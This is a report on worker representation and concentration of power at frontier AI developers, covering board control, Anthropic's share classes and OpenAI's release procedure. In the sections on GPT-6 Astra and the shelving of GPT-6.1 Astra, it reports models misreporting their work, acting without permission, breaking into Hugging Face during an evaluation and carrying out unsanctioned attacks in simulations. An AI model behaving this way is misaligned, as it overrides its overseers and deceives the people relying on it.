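# Worker representation in the governance of AI developers and its effect on concentration of power

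## What worker representation means and which power it might limit

Worker representation in corporate governance means giving a company's employees a formal role in decisions otherwise made by its shareholders, directors and executives. The best-known form is the worker director, a board member elected by employees with the same vote as other directors. Many countries give employees the right to put one of their own on the board, but the United States does not. American Compass' *A proposal for improving labor-management relations in the workplace* is one of several plans to change that. More recently, a few writers have applied the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, where a small number of founders, directors, investors and suppliers control the technology.

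Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that at OpenAI the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that a safety committee in the non-profit foundation above the company can halt the release. He could not readily tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say there. Employees have no vote in either arrangement as he describes it. If they had one seat on the board, their director could vote on a release only if the decision came to the board, rather than being left to the chief executive, and would then have one vote among several.

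### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own the company's stock and elect its directors. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but almost never on a product. The directors, meeting as a board, hire and supervise the chief executive and can fire him. Executives run the company and ordinarily choose what to sell, when and to whom. Germany and some other countries divide the board in two, with a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the executives but does not run the company.

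A reserved matter is a decision that executives may not make without approval from the board or a named group of voters. A company might reserve the purchase of another business or any borrowing above a certain sum. Much of the argument about who controls a model release is about whether the release is a reserved matter.

Anthropic shows how indirectly a vote for directors can affect a decision to release a model. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors (four out of seven, by Stokel-Walker's count). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, however, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing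 to do so. Employees with a right to elect one director would also have to act through the board, with fewer seats than the trust.

A deployment decision is a decision to release a model, widen access to it, use it inside the company, or supply it to a particular customer such as a military. Only a public release has an obvious launch date. Internal use can begin without anyone outside the company noticing, and a military contract may concern a model the public has used for months. According to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, Google agreed in 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A rule that gave employees a say only over launches would not cover an agreement like that.

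### Forms of worker influence

The weakest form is consultation. Management asks employees what they think, through a survey or an advisory panel, and then does as it likes.

Employees elect a works council, and the law gives it rights to information, to consultation and, on some matters, to consent, so that management cannot act on those matters alone. The term "codetermination", as EPI's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* uses it, covers both works councils and employee seats on company boards. Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2025) treat codetermination in the individual workplace separately from codetermination on the board. Federal labour law might make it hard for an American developer to set up a works council even if it wanted one. American Compass thinks Congress should amend the main federal labour statute to allow such bodies where there is no union.

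In union bargaining, employees negotiate a contract together and can strike if the talks fail. The parties often disagree about what the union may bargain over. About 1,200 staff at Google DeepMind's London office were approaching a ballot on a union when Steinhorn (2026) published interviews with supporters in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December. The organisers want a contract that would let employees refuse certain work on ethical grounds, above all technology that lets militaries automate killing. According to the employees, the company argues that they may legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to the union and includes no reply from the company. If the company's argument prevails, DeepMind staff could win union recognition and still have no say over deployment.

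Workers can also elect members of the board. If they elect a minority, their directors can help question the chief executive, but the other directors can outvote them. Two bills in the US Congress proposed giving workers a minority of seats. The Reward Work Act would have had workers elect a third of the board, and the Accountable Capitalism Act 40% (Roosevelt Institute, 2020). Under parity, workers and shareholders elect equal numbers of directors, so much depends on who breaks a tie. Under worker control, employees elect most of the board and so ultimately choose the chief executive.

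This order is rough. A union whose members can stop work may influence a company more than a lone director who is always outvoted. Employees can also act without representation by making an exit threat, a credible threat to leave together unless the company changes course. Frontier developers are unusually vulnerable to this. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist at the start of 2025, reports a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That is one person's guess, and the essay acknowledges that the number has grown, but researchers' pay reflects a real scarcity. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely regards this labour power as one of the main ways to influence the industry while legislation is lacking, but thinks researchers are weakening it by automating their own work.

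### Why owning shares is different from voting as a worker

Employee share ownership is hard to rank among forms of worker representation because it can give workers almost no control or nearly complete control. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in stock. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein observe in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* that these plans often give employees no formal way to influence company decisions.

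Votes that come with shares follow the number of shares. Take an Anthropic employee who owns 24,000 ordinary shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the company's seven co-founders held more than 240 million at the end of September 2026, counting certain options. In a shareholder vote the employee would weigh about one ten-thousandth as much as any one of them, and that is before anybody counts the founders' special voting share. In an election among workers she would weigh as much as the head of her department, or the person who answers support tickets. (Whether the head of department should have a vote is a design question of its own. Strine and colleagues deal separately with eligible voters and with the place of middle management.)

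An employee who owns shares can also keep them after she resigns or sell them to a stranger, whereas the vote she holds as a worker ends with her employment. Owning shares gives her a reason to want a higher share price, which a cautious release schedule may not produce.

A company can design its stock to give employees more voting power. A share class is a category of stock with its own voting and economic rights, which need not be proportional to each other. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created a class for employees with ten times the votes of common stock, and the Collective Intelligence Project expected employees to gain majority control of the board over time through these shares. Anthropic's special stock for employees gives them less power. It carries votes "only on certain limited matters" and has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's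 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Two kinds of concentrated power

People who worry that AI concentrates power tend to run two worries together.

One kind of power that worker representation might limit is the control a few people hold over a company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which don't include the trust's seats on the board. They decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in one person, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

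The other worry is that the company has power over people outside it, both the customers who depend on its models and the people a government might use them to watch or target. Lovely quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that future systems could read and interpret all the world's electronic communications and produce a list of anyone who disagrees with the government. Any organisation that holds such a system has that power, regardless of how many people direct the organisation. Some outside firms also have power over the developer, notably the compute suppliers, which provide the chips or data centres it uses to train and run its models.

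Worker seats on the board would spread control of the company among more people without directly reducing its power over outsiders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the prospectus figure cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If they elected some of the directors, many more people would share in running the company, but it would keep the same models and customers, and nobody outside it would gain a vote. Seats might even make the company stronger. Some AI staff fear that sharing power would slow their employer down, but the Brookings essay argues that companies that include their workforce thoughtfully can build faster. That is an attractive argument for worker power inside the firm, but it is close to an argument against it for anyone who wants to limit what the firm can do to others.

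Worker directors could also restrain a company's power over outsiders. If a board turned down a surveillance contract because its worker directors insisted, some outsiders would be safer. But the restraint would last only as long as the employees wanted it, and the people it protected could not vote to keep it. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that some decisions are not suited to a small group of employees, and suggests a separate council of experts and members of the public, perhaps with its own board seat.

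### When a worker vote limits a deployment decision

Worker representation can limit power only if four conditions all hold. The decision must reach the people who have the vote, and they must know enough to judge it. Their vote must be able to change the outcome. They must also be willing to oppose management.

Worker directors can be left out of a decision because a committee they don't sit on handles it. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the non-profit foundation, so an employee-elected director of the commercial company would not automatically be a member. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the board left a worker director off such a committee, that director might hear about a dangerous model late, or in summary.

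The Brookings essay's case for AI staff is that they are closest to the technology and know which fixes would help. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees do not always have the information a decision needs. Both can be right. An engineer who has spent weeks testing a model may understand its failures better than any director does, but know nothing about the terms on which a defence ministry will use it.

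A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. On a board of seven where everyone votes and a simple majority decides, one worker director is pivotal only when the other six split three to three. Suppose Anthropic's employees elected one of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Whenever the trust's four directors agreed, the worker director's vote would not change the outcome.

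Workers' willingness to restrain executives is harder to judge in advance, and in the best-known episode staff used their influence to restore one. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees threatened to leave en masse, investors also pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff had no votes on the board and did not need any, because they could exert pressure by threatening to quit. The episode is an imperfect test of whether staff favour caution, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about AI safety. The DeepMind union drive, which grew largely out of objections to military use, is evidence that some staff will oppose management. The Collective Intelligence Project doubts that employees will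 reliably act in the public interest when a few of them stand to make a great deal of money.

### Worker directors at frontier developers in December 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a worker director. Stokel-Walker describes no employee-elected seat on either board, and Anthropic's own summary of its share classes lists none. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, the trust elects the majority of directors, and shareholders elect the rest in a vote that the founders control. US law lets companies put workers on their boards voluntarily, as the Roosevelt Institute notes, so the lack of worker directors is a choice by the people who control these two firms.

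There is less evidence on other developers. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that DeepMind's London staff aimed to make theirs the first frontier developer in the world to unionise, which suggests that the industry had little formal worker representation of any kind in May 2026. The Brookings essay, which considered OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, treated an employee-elected director as hypothetical, but it is almost two years old and did not survey boards. These sources do not establish who sits on the boards of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Mistral or the Chinese developers. If any of them has a worker director, it is most likely a company in a country whose law requires one.

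## Who approves a model release at OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI's published rules describe how a model gets from the end of training to launch. Staff test the model, a group of senior employees advises on it, and executives approve it. A committee of directors can still hold it back after that. Google, Meta and SpaceX also leave most of this work to staff and executives, but their directors have less protection if they oppose a release, because founders who control most of the shareholder votes can replace them.

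### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. They compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology if it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

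Two reports, one on the model's abilities and one on its safeguards, then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI, the group judges how much risk remains and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees the decision and is the only body in this chain whose members do not work for the chief executive.

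OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and adds dangers such as the manipulation of public opinion. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to record why it considers a deployed model's risk acceptable. OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and sometimes from outside experts.

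OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in the summer of 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. It first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and it launched the model on 3 September.

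The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached Critical, the highest danger level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. It held back larger training runs until 28 August, strengthened its monitoring, and restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before judging the safeguards sufficient. Reaching the Critical level delayed Astra by some weeks, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, decided when the delay could end. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions a review by directors, though one may well have taken place, since OpenAI's policy provides for it.

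Some OpenAI staff had access to GPT-6 Astra before the public did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people want of it) that could block internal use. After these tests, Astra models went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company as coding agents. This wider internal use matters if the model helps to build its successor, and it involves no public launch that a director could stop.

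It has also become harder to know who prepares the evidence. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. That entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of what changed in practice. Such a reorganisation could leave the approval procedure unchanged, but a director who reads a safety report still needs to know whether its writers answer to someone with a launch date to meet.

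### The Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's directors and holds special voting rights that no other shareholder has. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation kept control when the company reorganised in October 2025 and the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

When OpenAI's reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Any shares issued since then would have diluted these stakes. OpenAI does not break down the 47%, but employees could not appoint a director even if they owned all of it.

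The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It therefore has a large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI presents this as a strength, because the charity will have more to spend if the business does well. But the same interest might make a director less willing to accept a costly delay.

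The two boards also have mostly the same members. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them were also the Group's voting directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends Group board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year of the reorganisation a second Foundation director would also have no vote on the Group's board.

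In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the Group's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. An observer can argue against a release at a Group board meeting but cannot vote. Christiano also joined the safety committee, where he has a formal role. He keeps his government post, where he is to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

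OpenAI has confirmed in its announcements that Kolter and Christiano are current committee members. The other members it named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three were still Foundation directors in June 2026, so they are probably still on the committee, though the announcement of Christiano's appointment does not list them. No member holds a seat as an employee representative.

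Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). By September, OpenAI had made it an independent committee under Kolter, without Altman as a member. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) gave it, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns had been dealt with. That wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee could act alone, but under the 2025 structure it can halt a release.

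Executives brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and the committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams. This gives some employees a way to reach directors, but no right to be heard. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so it could ask about internal use or a military customer. However, OpenAI has spelled out the committee's power to stop releases, but not any power to stop customer contracts.

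OpenAI's account of its structure contains no plan for a stock market listing, although the OECD entry refers to preparations for a major one. People who bought listed shares would have no more say over the board than OpenAI's employees have now, unless the Foundation gave up its right to appoint directors.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had launched the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, 25 days earlier. The timing was awkward because the new model was aimed partly at software developers, and the company's annual conference for them was the next day.

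OpenAI ran the tests itself, and public knowledge of the results comes largely from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The new model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Journal's report. But it was worse in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with work without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

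*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. The bar is unclear because the coverage gives no scores and, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out, the Journal did not name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this "laziness", but somebody at OpenAI had to decide that the improvement was not worth the extra deception.

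The coverage does not identify who decided to withdraw the model. Under OpenAI's published procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and leadership would have accepted or rejected it. Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. The reports also leave out whether any executive argued for a launch, whether staff objected to one, and whether the Safety and Security Committee discussed the model at all. The public evidence is consistent with the committee having had no part in the decision, and also with executives withdrawing the model because they expected the committee to block its release. In the second case, the directors' power would have affected the outcome without a vote.

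It is also unclear what OpenAI then did with the model internally. In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also says that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. That suggests a lower bar for internal use, though Jain does not say that GPT-6.1 Astra cleared it. OpenAI has said it will build later versions on the same underlying model.

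In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that it was left to the company. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to assess models before release. He also cites a report published the same day by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and a director relying on the company's own tests would have had little reason to doubt it.

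The case is evidence that OpenAI can give up a valuable launch without any worker on its board. It does not show how the company would behave if its executives wanted to launch and its safety staff did not. Jackson's objection would also apply to a board with worker directors, since people inside the firm would still make the decision.

### One worker director at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees could elect a director only if the Foundation promised to appoint whoever they chose. The Foundation would also have to give up its right to dismiss that director at will, or the director would serve only as long as the Foundation approved of them.

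Suppose it did both, and the new director joined the seven voting members of the Group's board as it stood in June 2026. A majority would then be five of eight. If the worker director and three others opposed releasing a model and the other four directors supported it, the vote would be tied. Assuming the chair has no casting vote, the release would be blocked if it needed the board's approval, but would go ahead if executives could release the model unless the board voted to delay it. OpenAI's published procedure looks more like the second arrangement, since leadership approves releases and directors oversee them. Making release a matter reserved for the board could increase a worker director's influence as much as a second seat would.

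A place on the Safety and Security Committee would probably be more useful to employees than one on the Group's board. If the members named in 2024 still serve, the committee has five people, and a worker director would need three of them to agree to a delay. The director would also receive briefings on test results and could compare them with what colleagues in the safety teams had found. But employees would need a seat on the charity's board to get onto the committee.

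Even there, the worker director could not block a release alone. They could stop internal use or a contract with a military only if someone brought it to the directors and enough of them agreed. They could insist on knowing who, if anyone, approved GPT-6.1 Astra's internal use, and could press for such decisions to come to the committee in future.

### Founders who can replace a board

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each have ordinary shares with one vote and another class with ten votes per share, held mainly by founders and other insiders. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else holds ordinary shares, the founder casts 100 votes and the others cast 90 combined. Alphabet also has a class with no votes, which lets it issue stock without weakening its founders' control.

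In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, though neither had a majority alone. Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told the US communications regulator some years ago that Elon Musk controlled nearly four-fifths of its votes. That figure predates SpaceX's purchase of xAI and SpaceX's stock market listing, but The Straits Times reported that power remained concentrated in Musk after the listing.

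Shareholders normally vote on each board seat separately, so anyone with a majority of the votes, even 52%, can fill every seat. If directors refused to approve a model the founder wanted to release, a founder with a majority could replace them at the next annual meeting, or sooner if the company's rules allowed it. Until then, the founder could not legally tell directors how to vote, and directors would still owe duties to the company and its other shareholders. They could delay the release for some months or resign publicly, but they would know from the start that opposing the founder could lose them their seats.

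At Meta and SpaceX the founder is also the chief executive, so a board that blocked a release would be defying the person who can replace its members. Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. Its directors could overrule the chief executive and keep their seats as long as the two founders did not unite against them.

Many release decisions would not reach these boards anyway. Under the companies' 2025 safety frameworks, Google DeepMind sent internal councils its plans for models nearing a dangerous level of ability, and a leadership team at Meta approved releases. xAI planned to make designated employees responsible for particular risks. Unless release decisions are reserved for the parent company's board, its directors may never vote on them.

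A single worker director at Alphabet could question the chief executive about a Gemini release and vote on any proposal that reached the board, but could not block the release, or Google's agreement to supply the US Department of Defense, if the other directors were in favor. At Meta, a worker director could ask for a safety review and make it awkward to refuse, but Zuckerberg could replace every director who sided with them. Musk would have similar power at SpaceX. If a statute guaranteed the worker's seat, the founder could not remove the worker director but could fill the rest of the board with people who would outvote them. If only the company's own rules provided for the seat, a founder who controlled both the board and the shareholder vote could abolish it.

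A worker director might also not represent the people who develop the models. Most of Alphabet's employees do not train frontier models, and SpaceX employs many people to build rockets and satellites. In a vote of all staff, AI researchers could easily lose to a candidate with other priorities. That may be fair to the other employees, but it weakens the case for worker directors as a way of bringing knowledge of the models into the boardroom.

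### Google DeepMind as a subsidiary

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory remains part of the Alphabet group. Under UK company law, shareholders can remove directors by a simple majority vote, so a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can remove the subsidiary's directors. DeepMind's leaders tried for years to negotiate more independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success.

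A worker director at DeepMind's British company would therefore sit one level below the people with the final say. They might learn about research plans earlier than a director of Alphabet would, and could vote on whatever the British company's board had to approve. But Google sells Gemini through its own products and cloud business, and Google made the agreement with the Pentagon. If the subsidiary's board refused to take part in some work, Alphabet could replace the directors who had refused or give the work to staff elsewhere in the group. To stop a release that Google wanted, DeepMind's employees would need either a vote at Alphabet, where the founders could still outvote them, or a contract that bound the parent company.

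## Anthropic's share classes and the vote given to employees

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, Alphabet or Meta, has designed a special class of stock for its employees. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and planned to create this stock, called Class E, at the same time. Class E shares carry votes, but the votes appear to concern changes to how the company is controlled, not what it releases. An employee's voting weight depends mostly on how much stock she has promised to charity.

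### Five classes of stock

The founders of Alphabet and Meta keep control through stock with ten votes a share. Anthropic has five share classes, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Vote on general matters | Special power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and staff who own stock | One per share | None | Yes |
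| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total | None | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | None reported | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

General matters include mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. Economic rights are a claim on the company's money, through dividends or the proceeds of a sale.

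Anthropic's Class N shares carry the same economic rights as Class A shares but no say in ordinary shareholder votes. A Class N share generally converts to a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon receive Class N shares.

According to Lichtenberg's headline, part of the idea also came from the New York Times. A family trust has long controlled a separate class of the newspaper company's stock that elects most of its directors. Anthropic's trust has the same role, but its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

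### How one share outvotes all the others

Class F is a single share whose number of votes changes. If the Class A shares carry A votes between them, and the Class F share carries F, the company's rule is that F must be 50.1% of the total:

F / (A + F) = 0.501, so F = A × 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1.004A.

With a billion Class A votes, the founders' share carries about 1.004 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share rises to about 2.008 billion votes, so the new shares do not reduce the founders' proportion of the vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus in what looks like machine-translated English, explains that the company fixes the number of votes the founders' share carries on the date it sets for each vote.

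In practice the founders' lead will be larger than 0.2 percentage points, because the 50.1% is a share of all votes that could be cast, and many small investors never vote. If a fifth of the Class A votes go unused, Class F shares would account for about 56% of the votes cast.

The founders also own Class A stock. After the listing, each held about 3.2% of that class, which Financial Express puts at 1.6% of Anthropic's total voting power. Together with the founders' special share, these seven holdings give them about 61% of the votes, while they own roughly 22% of Class A. The founders don't have to vote their own shares the way Founder LLC votes, so one who is outvoted inside that company can still publicly vote against the others, but will lose that vote too.

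### Decisions inside Founder LLC

Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, whatever their job or personal holding. While all seven remain, four can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, would need the votes of two other founders. Four founders together own about 13% of Class A.

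Control by these seven people is less concentrated than Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, but they have worked together for years and nobody else can take part in the decision by buying stock. Protos noted that even Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but a tie becomes possible if one abstains or leaves. Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority, but does not list them. When the founders fail to reach a majority, Class F generally copies the Class A vote, provided enough holders take part, which gives ordinary shareholders the decision. For example, if the founders split three to three on a merger and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, Founder LLC casts 60% of its votes for the merger and 40% against, and the merger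 passes by the same margin.

Class F has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, about 18 months in all. Four of the seven founders could leave without starting the 90-day count, and two of the remaining three would then make a majority. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

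It is unclear what makes a founder "eligible". If founders must work at Anthropic to be eligible, the board could in principle shrink the group by dismissing its members, which would give the directors some power over the people who elect part of the board.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Investors who dislike the board's decisions will therefore need more than one meeting to replace all the directors they elect.

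### What Class E gives employees

According to thezvi, who has published the most detailed public account of Class E, the number of these shares an employee gets is almost entirely proportional to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Votes are counted by share, so an early engineer who has pledged 200,000 shares would have about a thousand times as many votes as a recruiter who joined last year and pledged 200. A colleague who has pledged nothing would have few votes or none.

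Class E differs from ordinary share ownership because it rewards people for stock they intend to give away. It also differs from an election for a worker director, in which each employee would have one vote. Thezvi explains that Class N exists partly so that a Public Benefit Fund will not vote. If pledged stock ends up in that fund, an employee who gives away her shares also gives up their ordinary votes. Anthropic may want to give donors back some of that lost influence.

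Weighting votes by pledges might produce a more cautious electorate than weighting them by wealth, because an employee who has promised most of her stock to charity will personally gain less from a rise in the share price. But she may still want the price to rise so that her charities get more. The voters with the most weight will also tend to be early employees with large holdings, who probably know the founders well and have reasons to be loyal to them.

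Thezvi also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is the best clue to the purpose of Class E, because it suggests that employees vote on proposals to override the trust or change its powers. It does not show what else they can vote on.

How Anthropic counts the votes would matter a great deal. In an invented example, the founders have 50 votes, employees have 50, and overruling the trust takes 60. If Anthropic counts all the votes together, the founders need a fifth of the employee votes. If it requires a separate majority of Class E, the founders need more than half of the employee votes, and employees who side with the trust have a real veto. The public accounts do not settle which method is closer to the one Anthropic uses.

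Class E's reputation as a tie-breaker does not fit the known rule for a deadlock among the founders, under which their share follows the Class A vote. The reputation may instead refer to the Class E vote deciding the outcome when the trust and the founders disagree, but this is a guess based on thezvi's conclusion, not a reported term.

It is unknown who can call a vote of Class E holders, and whether employees can start one themselves. If only the founders or the board can, staff can vote only on questions put to them. It is also unclear what happens to the shares when an employee leaves. Anthropic issues them only to employees, so it would be natural for a leaver to lose them, but a rule tied to charitable pledges might work differently. This matters to a safety researcher thinking of voting against her managers, because they might be able to end her vote by dismissing her.

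Employees do not fully control whether Class E survives, because it expires when Class F does. If enough founders leave, the founders and employees both lose their special votes. The founders might also end both classes deliberately by dissolving Founder LLC, but they would give up their own control. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, ordinarily gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. That would prevent the company from abolishing Class E without the class's approval, unless the charter lets the company take the shares back in some other way.

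None of the reported terms gives employees a vote on deployment decisions. There is no sign that Class E holders could stop Anthropic from releasing a model that its safety staff considered dangerous, or from supplying one to a military. They may have some influence over who appoints the majority of the board, and so a very indirect influence over releases. But their reported power is to help the founders overrule the trust, so employees who wanted to restrain the founders could only refuse to help.

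### The board and the trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills the majority, and Founder LLC has enough votes to fill the rest, so public investors cannot choose any directors while Class F lasts. Employees don't choose any directors either, but four founders could give one of the remaining seats to a candidate elected by staff at any time, without buying more shares or needing the trust's approval.

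Thezvi adds that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. The trust has a majority of only one seat, so any condition on a single seat could matter. If the trust needed someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it would have three directors it chose alone, the same number as the founders.

The directors in October 2026 included both Amodeis and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who leads the independent directors. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither man works for the chief executive, which should make it easier to disagree with him. But because they don't train or test models at Anthropic, they must rely on what staff and executives bring them, and the committee has no employee representative to tell them what is missing.

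Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, the group of directors that normally proposes board candidates. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and senior executive, on that committee, which most listed companies reserve for independent directors.

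Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose power over the board would grow in stages until they chose most of its members. Under the original design, the trustees also choose their own successors, so employees have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

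The trustees can stop a release only through the directors, and replacing directors takes time. Threatening to replace them could work well in a months-long dispute about the company's general direction, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a launch that is a few days away.

### Could shareholders strip the trust of its powers?

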